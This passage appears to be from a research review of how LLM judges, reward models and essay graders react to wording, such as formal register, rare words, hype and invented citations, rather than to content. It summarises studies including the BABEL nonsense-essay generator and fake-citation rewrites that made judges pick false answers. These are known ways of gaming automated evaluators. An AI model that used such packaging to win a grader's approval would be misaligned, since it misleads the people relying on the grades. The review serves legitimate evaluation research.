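Language models can be stricter about mistakes than human graders. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and Llama with human graders on essays by American school students. The models seemed to take spelling and grammar mistakes into account, while people tended to give higher marks to longer essays with more connecting words, regardless of mistakes. The models were therefore too strict if human grades are the standard, but the grading rubric included spelling and grammar, so the human graders were too lenient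 by that measure.

Essays by second-language writers are more realistic than rewrites but harder to interpret. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) graded 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, using a version of Google's Gemma 3 further trained on 480 human-scored essays. Human graders had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within each band, Gemma gave higher scores to writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish than to those whose first language was Japanese, Korean or Chinese. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.21 points in the low band and about 0.3 points in both the medium and high bands.

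Gemma scored Korean writers below the average for their band and Spanish writers above it. The two groups contributed nearly the same number of training essays, 56 and 52, so an uneven mix of languages doesn't explain the gap.

The gap could still reflect real differences in quality, because the bands are wide. The high band runs from 4.0 to 5.0 and includes 61% of the German speakers' essays but only 17% of the Japanese speakers'. A group with that many strong essays probably also has more of them near the top of the band. Gayed can't separate this explanation from bias, because the public data include only the band, not the exact human score. The TOEFL also measures English, so some differences in wording should affect the score.

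### African American Language in reward models

African American Language (AAL), also called African American English, is a dialect with its own grammar, not a casual form of standard English. A preference against it therefore isn't strictly a preference for formal wording, but this section includes it because a model may treat features of the dialect as slang or mistakes.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with one answer labelled as better and one as worse. Rule-based software translated the prompts and answers from mainstream American English into African American Language (AAL). All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAL, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred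 a refusal in the mainstream version, but in the AAL version ("What my partner iPhone PIN?") it preferred the answer that gave the PIN.

Every model also scored the mainstream version of an answer above its AAL translation, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them based on tweets, six models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred AAL and two showed no clear preference.

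The human-written pairs have no prompts, and tweets look little like the chatbot answers that reward models usually score, so some difference was likely. The direction of translation may matter too. The first set was translated from mainstream English into AAL, and the tweets were translated from AAL into mainstream English. A reward model that gave lower scores to stilted, translated text would tend to favour mainstream English in the first set and AAL in the second. The software's output was somewhat stilted. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated texts from one part of it 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

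RATE was designed for this kind of problem. Translating the AAL answers back into mainstream English and comparing the two translations would show how much of the preference remains when both answers are translations. Until someone does that, the drop in accuracy is better evidence of harm than the preference for mainstream English, because it comes from comparing two answers in the same dialect. Mistakes in the translation could still account for part of the drop.

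Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 models favoured a reply in mainstream English when the user's prompt was in AAL. That preference may suit a chatbot's own replies. They cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. But the same preference could be unfair when the model grades a student.

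### Long, rare words before and after LLMs

The concern that software rewards sophisticated vocabulary is much older than LLMs. In 1966 Ellis Page, the pioneer of automated essay scoring, suggested that a computer could gauge a student's word choice by the share of words not on a list of common ones. Perelman (2020) explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the testing company ETS later built a similar idea into its e-rater software. One part of an essay's score rose with the length and rarity of its words, whether or not they made sense together.

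In 2014 Perelman and three students built the BABEL generator to exploit weaknesses in automated essay scoring. It takes up to three keywords and returns pages of nonsense, such as the claim that "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". On a practice version of the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants, the automated scorer e-rater gave 16 of 38 BABEL essays the top score of 6. This result doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because e-rater also rewarded length and 14 of those 16 essays had at least 950 words.

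In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. The scores stayed the same 80% to 90% of the time, so a student who memorised a few impressive words could expect only an occasional gain. They also built a detector for BABEL-generated essays. It flagged 76 of 434,656 real submissions, all of which human experts had given the lowest score or judged impossible to score.

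Perelman reports that e-rater, an earlier automated essay grader, scored African American test takers lower than human graders did, and writers from mainland China higher. One likely reason is that e-rater detected non-standard verb forms well but missed many mistakes with articles, which are common among Chinese speakers.

The link between rare words and high marks began to weaken with neural networks. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) tested two neural scoring systems on BABEL essays. One nonsense essay still received respectable marks, 22 out of 30 from the first system and 18 from the second, but the second system lowered its score for words like "legerdemain" and raised it for common words like "celebration".

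Padding an answer is less likely to raise its score when the grader is an LLM. When Walsh and Ivan repeated each answer in full, scores fell by 0.24 standard deviations. The same change had raised scores in an earlier neural system by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Walsh and Ivan's scorer also heavily penalised answers to the wrong question. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental did raise scores, but only by 0.16 standard deviations.

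LLM graders still seem to assess language best. *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with 37 teachers on 20 German school essays. OpenAI's models agreed with the teachers most closely on criteria such as expression and spelling, and were less reliable on content. With only 20 essays and models from 2024, this is only suggestive, but if a grader judges language better than content, the language of an essay might influence its content marks.

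Polishing also seems to raise scores. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers scored human-written research papers higher when an LLM had polished more of the text. More formal wording may not be the reason, since polishing can also fix mistakes and clarify arguments, and a preference for machine-written prose would produce the same result. Sentence structure probably wasn't the cause, since it was the only measured feature that polishing didn't make more like that of LLM-written papers.

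*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on real student work. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities that already had official marks from staff. For the 608 assignments not used to choose the prompts, Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of the writing, combined them into six components, and tested how well these predicted the human marks and the models' averaged marks.

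People and models both gave higher marks to assignments that had richer vocabulary or were longer and more informative. But a component for sentence complexity and readability predicted only the models' marks. This looks like a register effect that people don't share, though it is small, at roughly 0.9 of a mark out of 100 per standard deviation of the component. The human estimate is also imprecise enough that a slope as large as the models' can't quite be ruled out.

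Together with the university a student attended, the six components explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' marks and 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. Some of that gap is noise, because averaging three models smooths out their individual quirks, whereas human markers often disagree in ways that no measure of the writing could predict. But the same factors still explained at least 32% of the variation in each individual model's marks, so the models' marks seem more closely related to surface features of the writing than the human marks are. The study only observes existing assignments, so it can't show that changing a student's sentences would change the mark.

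Two other components measured conversational and informal style, and neither reliably predicted the marks given by the models or the staff. Students know that psychology assignments call for academic English, so probably very few of the 608 were casual enough to trigger the two-point penalty for casual essays.

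## Tests that set polished wording against correct content

A judge that prefers elaborate wording makes a small mistake at worst when two answers are equally good, but a more serious one when the elaborate answer is wrong. For example, a judge might have to choose between "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" and "Sustained physical exertion precipitates chronic hypertension". The second sounds more like something a doctor would write, but it is false because hypertension is high blood pressure, so the judge has to put either the facts or the wording first. In a conflict test, experimenters build many pairs like this, in which the better-worded answer is wrong or empty, and count how often the judge picks it.

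Perelman's BABEL essays tested older essay-scoring software with impressive vocabulary and no content. Wu and Aji (2023) applied the idea to LLM judges in *Style Over Substance* (unrelated to the similarly titled 2026 study of research papers). They had crowd workers, experts and LLMs compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. The judges ranked answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

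Some of those judges were people, so the leniency wasn't limited to machines. The result is also only loosely related to elaborate wording, because a very short answer may leave out something the reader needs, and a grammatical mistake is a fault in any register. Later tests go further by writing the wrong answer in wording meant to impress.

### What the judge's choice reveals

The Bradley–Terry model shows how a conflict test relates to the rewriting experiments. Let d be the correct answer's lead over the wrong one when both are in plain wording, and let b be the bonus that the judge gives for elaborate wording. If only the wrong answer has the elaborate wording,

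P(judge picks the correct answer) = σ(d − b).

When both answers are correct and equally good, d is zero, so the experiment measures b but doesn't show whether b is ever large enough to make a judge choose a false answer. A conflict test checks this, because the judge picks the false answer more than half the time when b exceeds d.

The same bonus lowers accuracy more on questions where the judge's grasp of the subject is already weak. Suppose b is 1. A judge that picks the correct answer 90% of the time in plain wording has a d of about 2.2, and elaborate wording cuts its accuracy to 77%. A judge that starts at 60% drops to 36%.

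A judge can fail these tests often without being biased toward polished wording. If it can't tell which of two claims about exercise and blood pressure is true, it will pick the false one half the time, even if it ignores style. To measure the effect of polished wording, an experimenter needs a control in which the same judge compares the same two answers in plain wording. Without that control, the result depends heavily on which wrong answers the experimenter chose, because almost any judge will seem swayed by style if the wrong answers are nearly right.

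### Research ideas dressed up with hype

Language models can now propose research ideas far faster than anyone can test them, so developers use LLM judges to choose which ideas to test. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether those judges can tell a good idea from a well-presented one. The researchers took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences, in fields from computer science to biology and economics, and used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write variants, so that each idea had 15 versions.

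| Group | Versions |
|---|---|
| Reference texts | the unchanged original; a paraphrase; a plain version with the rhetoric removed |
| Style only | verbose; grand narrative; overconfident; stress on novelty; stress on applications |
| Changed substance | hollow (support removed, persuasive tone kept); flawed (logical weaknesses added); enriched (information added) |
| Mixtures | hollow with grand and novel framing; flawed and overconfident; enriched and verbose; grand, novel and applied all at once |

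SciStyleBench tests hype, meaning claims that an idea is visionary, certain to work or the first of its kind. None of these versions makes the wording more formal or technical. The grand narrative and verbose versions come closest to elaborate wording, but the instructions for the verbose version also call for more detail, so it may change more than style.

Six judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Four were general-purpose models with downloadable weights, and two were models adapted for scientific reviewing. Each judge worked under three conditions: no background reading, titles and abstracts from a fixed collection in the idea's field, and the 50 most relevant papers retrieved for that idea. Each condition had 9,000 texts to score.

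Ji and colleagues summarise the scores with three measures. Their Style Bias Index is meant to show how far a judge's scores move when only the style changes. For each idea and each of the five criteria, they calculate

| [J(styled) − J(plain)] − [J(paraphrase) − J(plain)] |

and then take the average. The plain version looks like the point of reference here, but its score appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving

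| J(styled) − J(paraphrase) |.

The index therefore compares each styled version with a paraphrase of the original. A paraphrase keeps any salesmanship in the original, so the index will understate the effect of boasting if the original was already boastful.

Taking absolute values causes a bigger problem, because it discards the direction of every change. A judge that adds half a point to every overconfident idea has an index of 0.5. So does a judge that takes half a point off every one, and so does a judge that raises a quarter of the scores by a point, lowers a quarter by a point and leaves the rest unchanged. The index therefore can't show whether a judge rewards overconfidence, penalizes it or reacts inconsistently.

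Noise alone can produce a sizeable index. If a judge ignores style but its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, the average absolute gap between two of its scores is about 0.56. Ji and colleagues report an average index of 0.566 for the four general-purpose judges. Some of that must be a real response to style, but we can't tell how much from the index alone. The benchmark already contains the texts for a rough check, since the score gap between the unchanged original and its paraphrase would show how far scores move when someone rewords an idea without adding hype.

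The other two measures are win rates. The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs (enriched against plain, plain against hollow, and plain against flawed) in which the judge scores the better idea strictly higher. The Adversarial Win Rate directly tests wording against content. It is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain wording scores strictly higher than a weak idea in persuasive wording. Averaged over the four general-purpose judges and the three conditions, the Substance Recognition Rate is 0.504 and the Adversarial Win Rate is 0.554.

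Those averages hide large differences between the judges. Here are the results for each one, averaged over the three conditions:

| Judge | Style index (lower is steadier) | Better idea scores higher | Plain strong idea beats packaged weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

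Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, worsens all three averages. Without it, the style index is 0.43, substance recognition is 0.62 and the conflict score is 0.70. The smallest judge, Qwen3.5-4B, does best on both win rates.

A rate near 0.5 can come from ties as well as from random guessing, because the better idea has to score strictly higher and a tie counts as a failure. A judge that scores the better idea higher in half the pairs and ties the rest has a rate of 0.5, even though it never prefers the weaker idea. A judge that guesses at random and never ties has the same rate. An unknown share of the pairs behind a conflict score of 0.554 were also ties, so packaged weak ideas didn't win all of the other 45%.

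The win rates also appear to rest on only 100 comparisons each, fewer than the size of the benchmark suggests. All of them are whole hundredths, and the values printed beside them as standard errors equal p(1 − p)/100, which is the variance of a proportion p measured on 100 pairs. The standard error is the square root of that variance, so a rate of 0.51 is uncertain by about 0.05, not the printed 0.0025. Small differences between judges could therefore easily be due to chance.

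### Did the packaging help the weak ideas?

The direct results in *Style Wins, Substance Loses* don't support its title, which suggests that hype led judges to prefer weak ideas to strong ones. If hype had helped weak ideas, the judges should have done worse on the conflict pairs than on the ordinary substance pairs, which had no extra hype. Instead, they did slightly better on average, and better in nine of the twelve combinations of general-purpose judge and condition.

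That doesn't prove the packaging was harmless, because the two sets contain different pairs. Telling an enriched idea from a plain one may be harder than telling a strong idea from a hollow one. The hollow version also keeps its persuasive tone in the ordinary pairs. A cleaner comparison would use the flawed ideas, which exist both with and without the overconfident wording. If judges chose a plain idea over its flawed version 70% of the time, but only 55% of the time when the same flawed version was worded confidently, the wording would explain the drop. The judges have already evaluated both versions, so Ji and colleagues could calculate this from existing scores.

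Part of the style index may also be legitimate, because clarity, the most sensitive of the five criteria at 1.185, is supposed to depend on wording. If the five criteria count equally, clarity alone makes up about two fifths of the 0.566, and the other four average about 0.41. In *Style over Substance?*, richer wording also raised the reviewers' clarity scores but left their overall ratings nearly unchanged. Feasibility came second in SciStyleBench, at 0.702, which is harder to justify because a grand narrative doesn't make an experiment easier to run.

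A low style index doesn't by itself show that a judge is good. OpenReviewer, one of the specialised judges, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further to review papers. With the fixed collection of abstracts in its prompt, its style index was only 0.078, so hype appeared to have little effect on its scores. But it never scored the better idea higher in either kind of pair. A judge that gave every idea a 6 would show the same pattern, because its scores wouldn't change with style or quality. Ji and colleagues call this score collapse, and insist for this reason that readers take the three measures together.

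A milder form of the same pattern seems to occur elsewhere in the results. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had retrieved papers to read, its style index fell from 0.487 to 0.202, but its substance recognition also fell from 0.76 to 0.40, and its conflict score from 0.75 to 0.42. The background reading had mostly made the judge worse at telling ideas apart, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the index alone that the judge had become fairer.

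These results assume that the style-only rewrites left the ideas unchanged. Two annotators compared 320 rewrites with their sources and found that the scientific substance was intact in 93.1% of pairs, the quality was unchanged in 90.9%, and the differences were mainly presentational in 97.9%. The exceptions were most common in the most heavily hyped version, which combines grand, novel and applied framing. There, 5 of 40 rewrites changed the substance and 7 changed the perceived quality. A judge could be right to score those rewrites differently.

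Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each list with the top of the plain list. Under 5% of the top five changed, and 15.9% of the top thirty, or roughly five ideas. This probably understates the risk for someone choosing which ideas to fund. Every idea in a given ranking was written in the same style, so a bonus that was equal for all of them wouldn't affect the order. In a real competition, some applicants boast and others don't, so even an equal bonus for each boast would change the order. The benchmark could test that directly by ranking hyped and plain ideas in one list.

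### False answers with invented citations

A much stronger result comes from false answers that appear to have research behind them. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the incorrect answer with fake citations, references to made-up studies and scholarly phrases such as "empirically validated", and rewrote the correct one to sound casual or unsure. The judge then had to say which answer was correct, with no ties allowed.

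One question asks what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens. The incorrect answer is that "Sokolov et al. documented that phones die if charged past 100%". The prompt tells the judge to focus on factual correctness, so the invented citation should not affect its judgment.

Yin and colleagues built a second test from the same collection, in which the incorrect answer sounds certain ("It is an indisputable fact that...") but cites nothing, and the instructions for the correct answer call for hedging. These are the shares of questions on which each judge picked the correct answer without any warning about bias:

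| Judge | False answer sounds certain | False answer has citations and jargon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 92.8% | 51.0% |

Gemma's 51% is no better than guessing between two answers. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the three, still chose the false answer on 106 of the 500 questions.

Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy for the answers before rewriting, which would be the ideal control, but the certainty test is a fair substitute. It uses the same kind of questions, and the judges got at least 92% of them right, so gaps in their training evidently affected few of the answers. Such gaps can't explain the drop of 20 to 42 percentage points when the false answers came with a scholarly apparatus. A confident tone alone also seems to have little effect on these judges when there is a clear fact to check it against.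 It had more effect on the LLM reviewers in *Style over Substance?*, perhaps because whether a paper deserves acceptance is much less clear-cut than a factual question such as whether hair grows after death.

The test doesn't show how much of the loss comes from wording. The rewriting prompt asks for citations and jargon together, but the phone example relies almost entirely on a citation and contains no technical terms. The jargon the prompt suggests, such as "peer-reviewed consensus", makes a claim about evidence, whereas "normotension" is only a harder word for healthy blood pressure. A judge might trust the first and be indifferent to the second. The correct answers also became more casual, so the test compares casual answers directly with scholarly ones. Two more sets of false answers would separate these influences, one with citations in plain wording and one with technical vocabulary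 but no citations.

A few of the judges' apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. One question asks what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in the *Lancet* confirmed. The paper, later retracted as fraudulent, did assert a link between vaccination and autism, and the answer labeled false is that it "documented" one. The answer labeled correct is a hesitant denial of any link, ending "not totally sure though". The denial is right about vaccines, but the other answer is closer to what the question asks, so a person might pick it without believing anything false about vaccines. The researchers checked by hand whether 50 examples of each type read naturally and kept the original claim, but this wouldn't catch a flawed question.

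Even so, a handful of bad questions can't account for 106 errors when the same model made about five on the certainty test. Of all the conflict tests on LLM judges, this one gives the clearest sign that presentation can make a judge err on facts it otherwise gets right. Yin and colleagues also test prompts that reduce the effect. But the test mainly shows that judges favor answers that appear to be backed by evidence, and it doesn't prove that they reward sophisticated vocabulary.

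### When the wording is what the judge has to grade

The judges in those tests were supposed to grade truth or scientific merit, so any reward for style was an error. But a judge of literary quality is supposed to respond to the wording, and the question is whether it does so sensibly.

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes tests by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. He started with three deliberately bare sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and noticing a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions with words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The most extreme were close to gibberish, with phrases like "eschaton pooling in existential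 void beneath fluorescent hum". ("Eschaton" is a theological term for the end of the world.) Heilig repeated the tests many times, and the models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on.

This is a conflict test of a sort, because the ornate version has lost its meaning. By the rubric standard, however, the models' error is less obvious than it was for the charging phone. The instruction was to rate literary quality, and the plain text, three flat sentences about a man in the rain, has very little of it. A high rating for gibberish still looks wrong, but the gap between the two ratings could partly reflect a fair opinion of the plain text. The Star gives no scores, so readers can't tell whether the rating rose from 2 to 9 or only from 5 to 6. A better comparison would add a third text, in good plain prose, and check whether the nonsense is rated above that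 too.

Heilig's tests also need a human baseline. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved, told AFP that it isn't clear to him that humans are so very different. Evidence from poetry gives that doubt some support. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment on Czech poems, readers rated how much sense each poem made. Modern poems by people averaged 1.61 and deliberate nonsense poems by people averaged 1.71, a difference well within the margin of error. Modern poems written by AI made more sense, at 2.49. Serious modern poetry can evidently be as hard to follow as nonsense, so a reader can't dismiss a line about an eschaton merely because it is obscure. But the readers rated sense, not quality, so the results don't show that people would give Heilig's sentences high marks.

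Another of Heilig's findings is closer to the question of wording and substance, because style wasn't the criterion. When he added nonsense to an argument and asked GPT to evaluate it, the nonsense sometimes helped the argument and sometimes hurt it. A judge might fairly mark an argument down for containing gibberish, but has no good reason to mark it up, since a string of pseudo-literary words adds no support.

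Heilig also noticed that, after he described a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to label some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had adapted the model to recognise them. Whatever the cause, this is a problem for anyone who repeats published tests, because a model that has learned particular test sentences may flag them as suspect and still rate new ones of the same kind highly.

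Results from other models are evidence against a general preference for fancy words. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, took the opposite approach from Heilig, weakening one feature at a time in five canonical passages by writers such as Virginia Woolf and George Orwell. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, rated each version for quality on a ten-point scale, and Moëll repeated the procedure five times. Simpler vocabulary lowered the rating by only 0.41 points on average, give or take 0.46, so the true effect may be zero. Simpler structure lowered it by 2.8 points, and replacing the writer's voice with a generic one lowered it by 2.3. A second model, Qwen QwQ, showed the same broad pattern.

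Woolf's writing lost 5.7 points when put in a generic voice, while Orwell's lost only 0.4, which fits their reputations, since Orwell's prose was already plain. DeepSeek's ratings of unaltered texts also had little to do with difficulty. The news reports in Moëll's collection were the hardest to read, at around a twelfth-grade level, and received 6 out of 10. The literary openings were at about a seventh-grade level and received between 8 and 10.

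Some of those scores may be higher because the texts are famous. DeepSeek named the author or the work in its reasoning for four of the five literary openings, and a passage from a famous novel may still be recognisable after its vocabulary is simplified. Moëll's own imitations of the same styles averaged 7.8, against 9.3 for the originals, although he notes that the imitations were worse. Whether rare words are removed or added may also matter. Moëll and Heilig could both be right if removing a rare word from good prose barely changes a judge's score but adding many to bad prose raises it a lot. No one has yet run both tests on the same model.

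Developers can also write a rubric that reverses the expected preference. *Frankentext* (2025) asked Claude to judge stories with a prompt that tells it to penalise "polished, ornamental, or overly literary prose that feels mechanical or detached". A high mark for the eschaton would clearly violate that rubric, whereas under Heilig's broader instruction it is a matter of taste, even if an odd one.

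### A legal exam with real examiners

A model can copy the fixed, very formal style of a court judgment without getting the law right. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik (a Polish model with 11 billion parameters) on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Candidates first answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts.

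All three models did respectably on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written judgments, which the official committee marked. An LLM judge also marked the answers against a reference answer, and its marks often differed from the committee's. The researchers had found the models' results satisfactory in earlier trials on past exams, before the committee saw any of their work. They list incorrect citations of legal provisions and weak argument among the models' failings, and the right legal phrasing can easily hide these problems of substance.

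Karp and colleagues wrote some of the wording themselves. For the section of each judgment on procedural requirements, they had the models extract facts such as filing dates and fees, and a program then inserted sentences the team had written in advance. That section would sound like a Polish judgment even if the model had extracted the wrong date.

The study can't show whether the formal style caused the LLM judge's errors, because every answer was in the same register and there was no plain version to compare. A judge can also miss a wrong citation because it lacks information about the statute. Three candidates are far too few to find a pattern in the disagreements. Unlike most conflict tests, the exam has a panel of specialists who know which answers are wrong. Lawyers could rewrite the same judgments in formal and plain language, each with correct and incorrect law, and have both the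 committee and the LLM judge mark all four versions. If the LLM judge scored formal judgments with the wrong law above plain ones with the right law, and the committee didn't, the style would be the likely cause.

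## Patterns in large collections of judge verdicts and human votes

In most of the tests so far, experimenters wrote the answers or had a model write them, so the results depend on how well the rewriting was done. Researchers have also collected large sets of paired answers that weren't written for experiments, along with people's votes on which answer is better. They can ask an LLM judge to vote on the same pairs, then look for features the winning answers share.

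These collections hold tens of thousands of pairs of answers, in the styles that chatbots and people use. But they can't show what caused a verdict, because the more formal answers may also be longer, better organised or written by stronger models.

Human votes on the same pairs help with this problem. If formal answers are better on average, people should favour them too, so the gap between the judge's preference and theirs is better evidence of bias than the judge's preference alone. The gap is still ambiguous, because a judge that identifies good content more reliably than people do will also pick more formal answers if those answers tend to have better content.

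### The same answers, judged by people and by GPT-4-Turbo

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for formality in *Feedback Forensics*. They used 10,000 pairs of answers from the MultiPref dataset, in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo each chose the better answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled which answer in each pair used more formal language, and did the same for 39 other traits.

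Their measure, which they call strength, multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the trait differs. They set chance agreement at 50%, so the formula reduces to something simple:

strength = (pairs the more formal answer won − pairs it lost) / all pairs

Pairs with no clear difference in formality add nothing to the top of the fraction but still count at the bottom. These are the results for three of the traits, with a range where the two sets of human votes differ:

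| The preferred answer is | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| more verbose | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| more structured in its formatting | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 |
| more formal | 0.10–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.17 |

People and GPT-4-Turbo both tend to prefer the more formal answer, and GPT-4-Turbo's preference is stronger. If formality differed in half the pairs, a preference strength of 0.17 for GPT-4-Turbo would mean that it chose the more formal answer in 67% of those pairs, compared with about 60% for the experts.

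Neither careless voting nor a taste for length explains that gap between GPT-4-Turbo and the non-experts. Careless votes should weaken all of a person's preferences by about the same proportion, but the non-experts liked verbose answers almost as much as GPT-4-Turbo did, while their preference for formal answers was about a quarter weaker than GPT-4-Turbo's. Formatting might explain part of the gap, since GPT-4-Turbo also liked structured answers somewhat more.

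The formality label itself is a bigger worry. Findeis and colleagues compared AI labels with their own for ten traits, but not for formality. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat Gemini's labelling on a separate set of chatbot answers, and the two models labelled casual language very differently. Measured against GPT-4o, the chat version of GPT-5.1 scored 0.03 for casual language with Gemini as the labeller and 0.63 with Claude. "More formal" in the table therefore reflects Gemini's labels, and a different labeller might have produced a different gap. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, is also old, dating from April 2024.

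### Letting the data suggest the differences

A list of traits drawn up in advance can reveal only preferences that someone already suspected. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) instead used GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers and propose traits on which they differed, such as a scale from formal to friendly. These traits predicted people's choices with 61% accuracy.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, use a more systematic method and newer judges. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each chose the better answer in 27,734 pairs from three collections of human preferences. The researchers left out questions with an objectively correct answer, because correctness would probably decide those. They then looked for recurring differences between the answers:

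1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's.
2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to compress that difference into 32 numbers, or features, and to rebuild the original difference from them. It may use only about four of the 32 for a typical pair, which pushes each feature to stand for one recurring kind of difference.
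3. GPT-5.1 reads the five pairs with the largest values on a feature and describes what separates the two answers.
4. GPT-5 mini applies that description to 100 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature if GPT-5 mini's choices match its values better than chance.

Eighteen of the 32 features passed the final check. An older statistical method, principal component analysis, produced only four that did.

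To find out whether a judge likes a feature, Wedgwood and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the pairs where the feature is active:

P(answer 1 wins) = σ(α + βD + γx)

D is 1 if the feature points towards answer 1 and 0 if it points towards answer 2, and x is the difference in word count. They then calculate the change in the predicted win rate when D goes from 0 to 1 and the lengths stay as they are, averaged over the pairs:

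Δ win rate = average of [σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx)]

For two answers of equal length, with α = −0.2 and β = 0.4, the first answer's predicted chance of winning rises from 45% to 55% when it is the one with the feature. The Δ win rate is therefore 10 percentage points.

The formula controls only for length. If formal answers also tend to be more cautious or better sourced, the measured effect of a feature that tracks formality will include the effects of those qualities. The features also miss much of what predicts the judges' choices. All 32 together improved on guessing only a third to a half as much as a neural network trained directly on those choices.

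On this general collection, the judges agreed with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 82% of the time. The disagreements that Wedgwood and colleagues highlight have little to do with register. For example, all three judges favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty.

A difference over formality could easily disappear in this collection, because it mixes people with opposite tastes. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed the method that Wedgwood and colleagues adapted. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, they applied it to each source of votes separately. Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred an informal tone, while raters in PRISM, a project that encouraged conversations about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, strongly disliked it. Both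 groups are in the collection of 27,734 pairs, so their preferences partly cancel out and the average describes neither group well.

### Academic advice on Reddit

Formality does come up in a second dataset, which contains comments from Reddit forums for academic and legal advice. GPT-5.1 was the only judge, and the researchers took the comment with more upvotes as the human choice. On the academic forum, many of the features tracked how wordy and formal a comment was. GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal comments, while Reddit users tended to favour concise, informal ones.

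At first sight, this looks like the bias in question. One advantage of the comparison is that people wrote nearly all of the comments, so GPT-5.1 had little chance to favour its own developer's models. On the general collection, it had picked answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did.

But GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit votes only about 30% of the time across the two forums, while random choices would agree about 50% of the time. With 10,418 pairs, chance can't explain a gap that large, so GPT-5.1's choices must systematically run against the votes.

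GPT-5.1 and Reddit users may have nearly opposite preferences about advice. Alternatively, someone may have swapped the labels for the more and less popular comments, which would turn 70% agreement, the usual figure on the general collection, into 30%. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but Wedgwood and colleagues don't explain the low agreement either. A swap would reverse the finding about Reddit users but not the one about GPT-5.1, whose preferences the researchers estimated from its own verdicts.

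Findings by Movva and colleagues give some reason to believe the labels. They analysed votes from a wider range of forums in the same Reddit data and found that slang or informal language raised a comment's win rate by 7 percentage points with length held constant. Anecdotes and encouragement raised it by 10 points, and joking instead of giving advice raised it by 3.

Those figures also show why Reddit votes are a poor human baseline for register. Reddit users upvote a comment because it is funny or kind, or because the writer has been through the same thing, without comparing it side by side with another answer. A reply that begins "I left my PhD in year four" will probably be informal, but readers may value the experience rather than the tone. GPT-5.1 may be wrong to discount that experience, but that would be a mistake about content rather than register.

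The length control doesn't fully separate formality from length either, because many of the features reflect both. The study is decent evidence that GPT-5.1 leans towards long, formal advice, but it doesn't show how much of that preference depends on the wording.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

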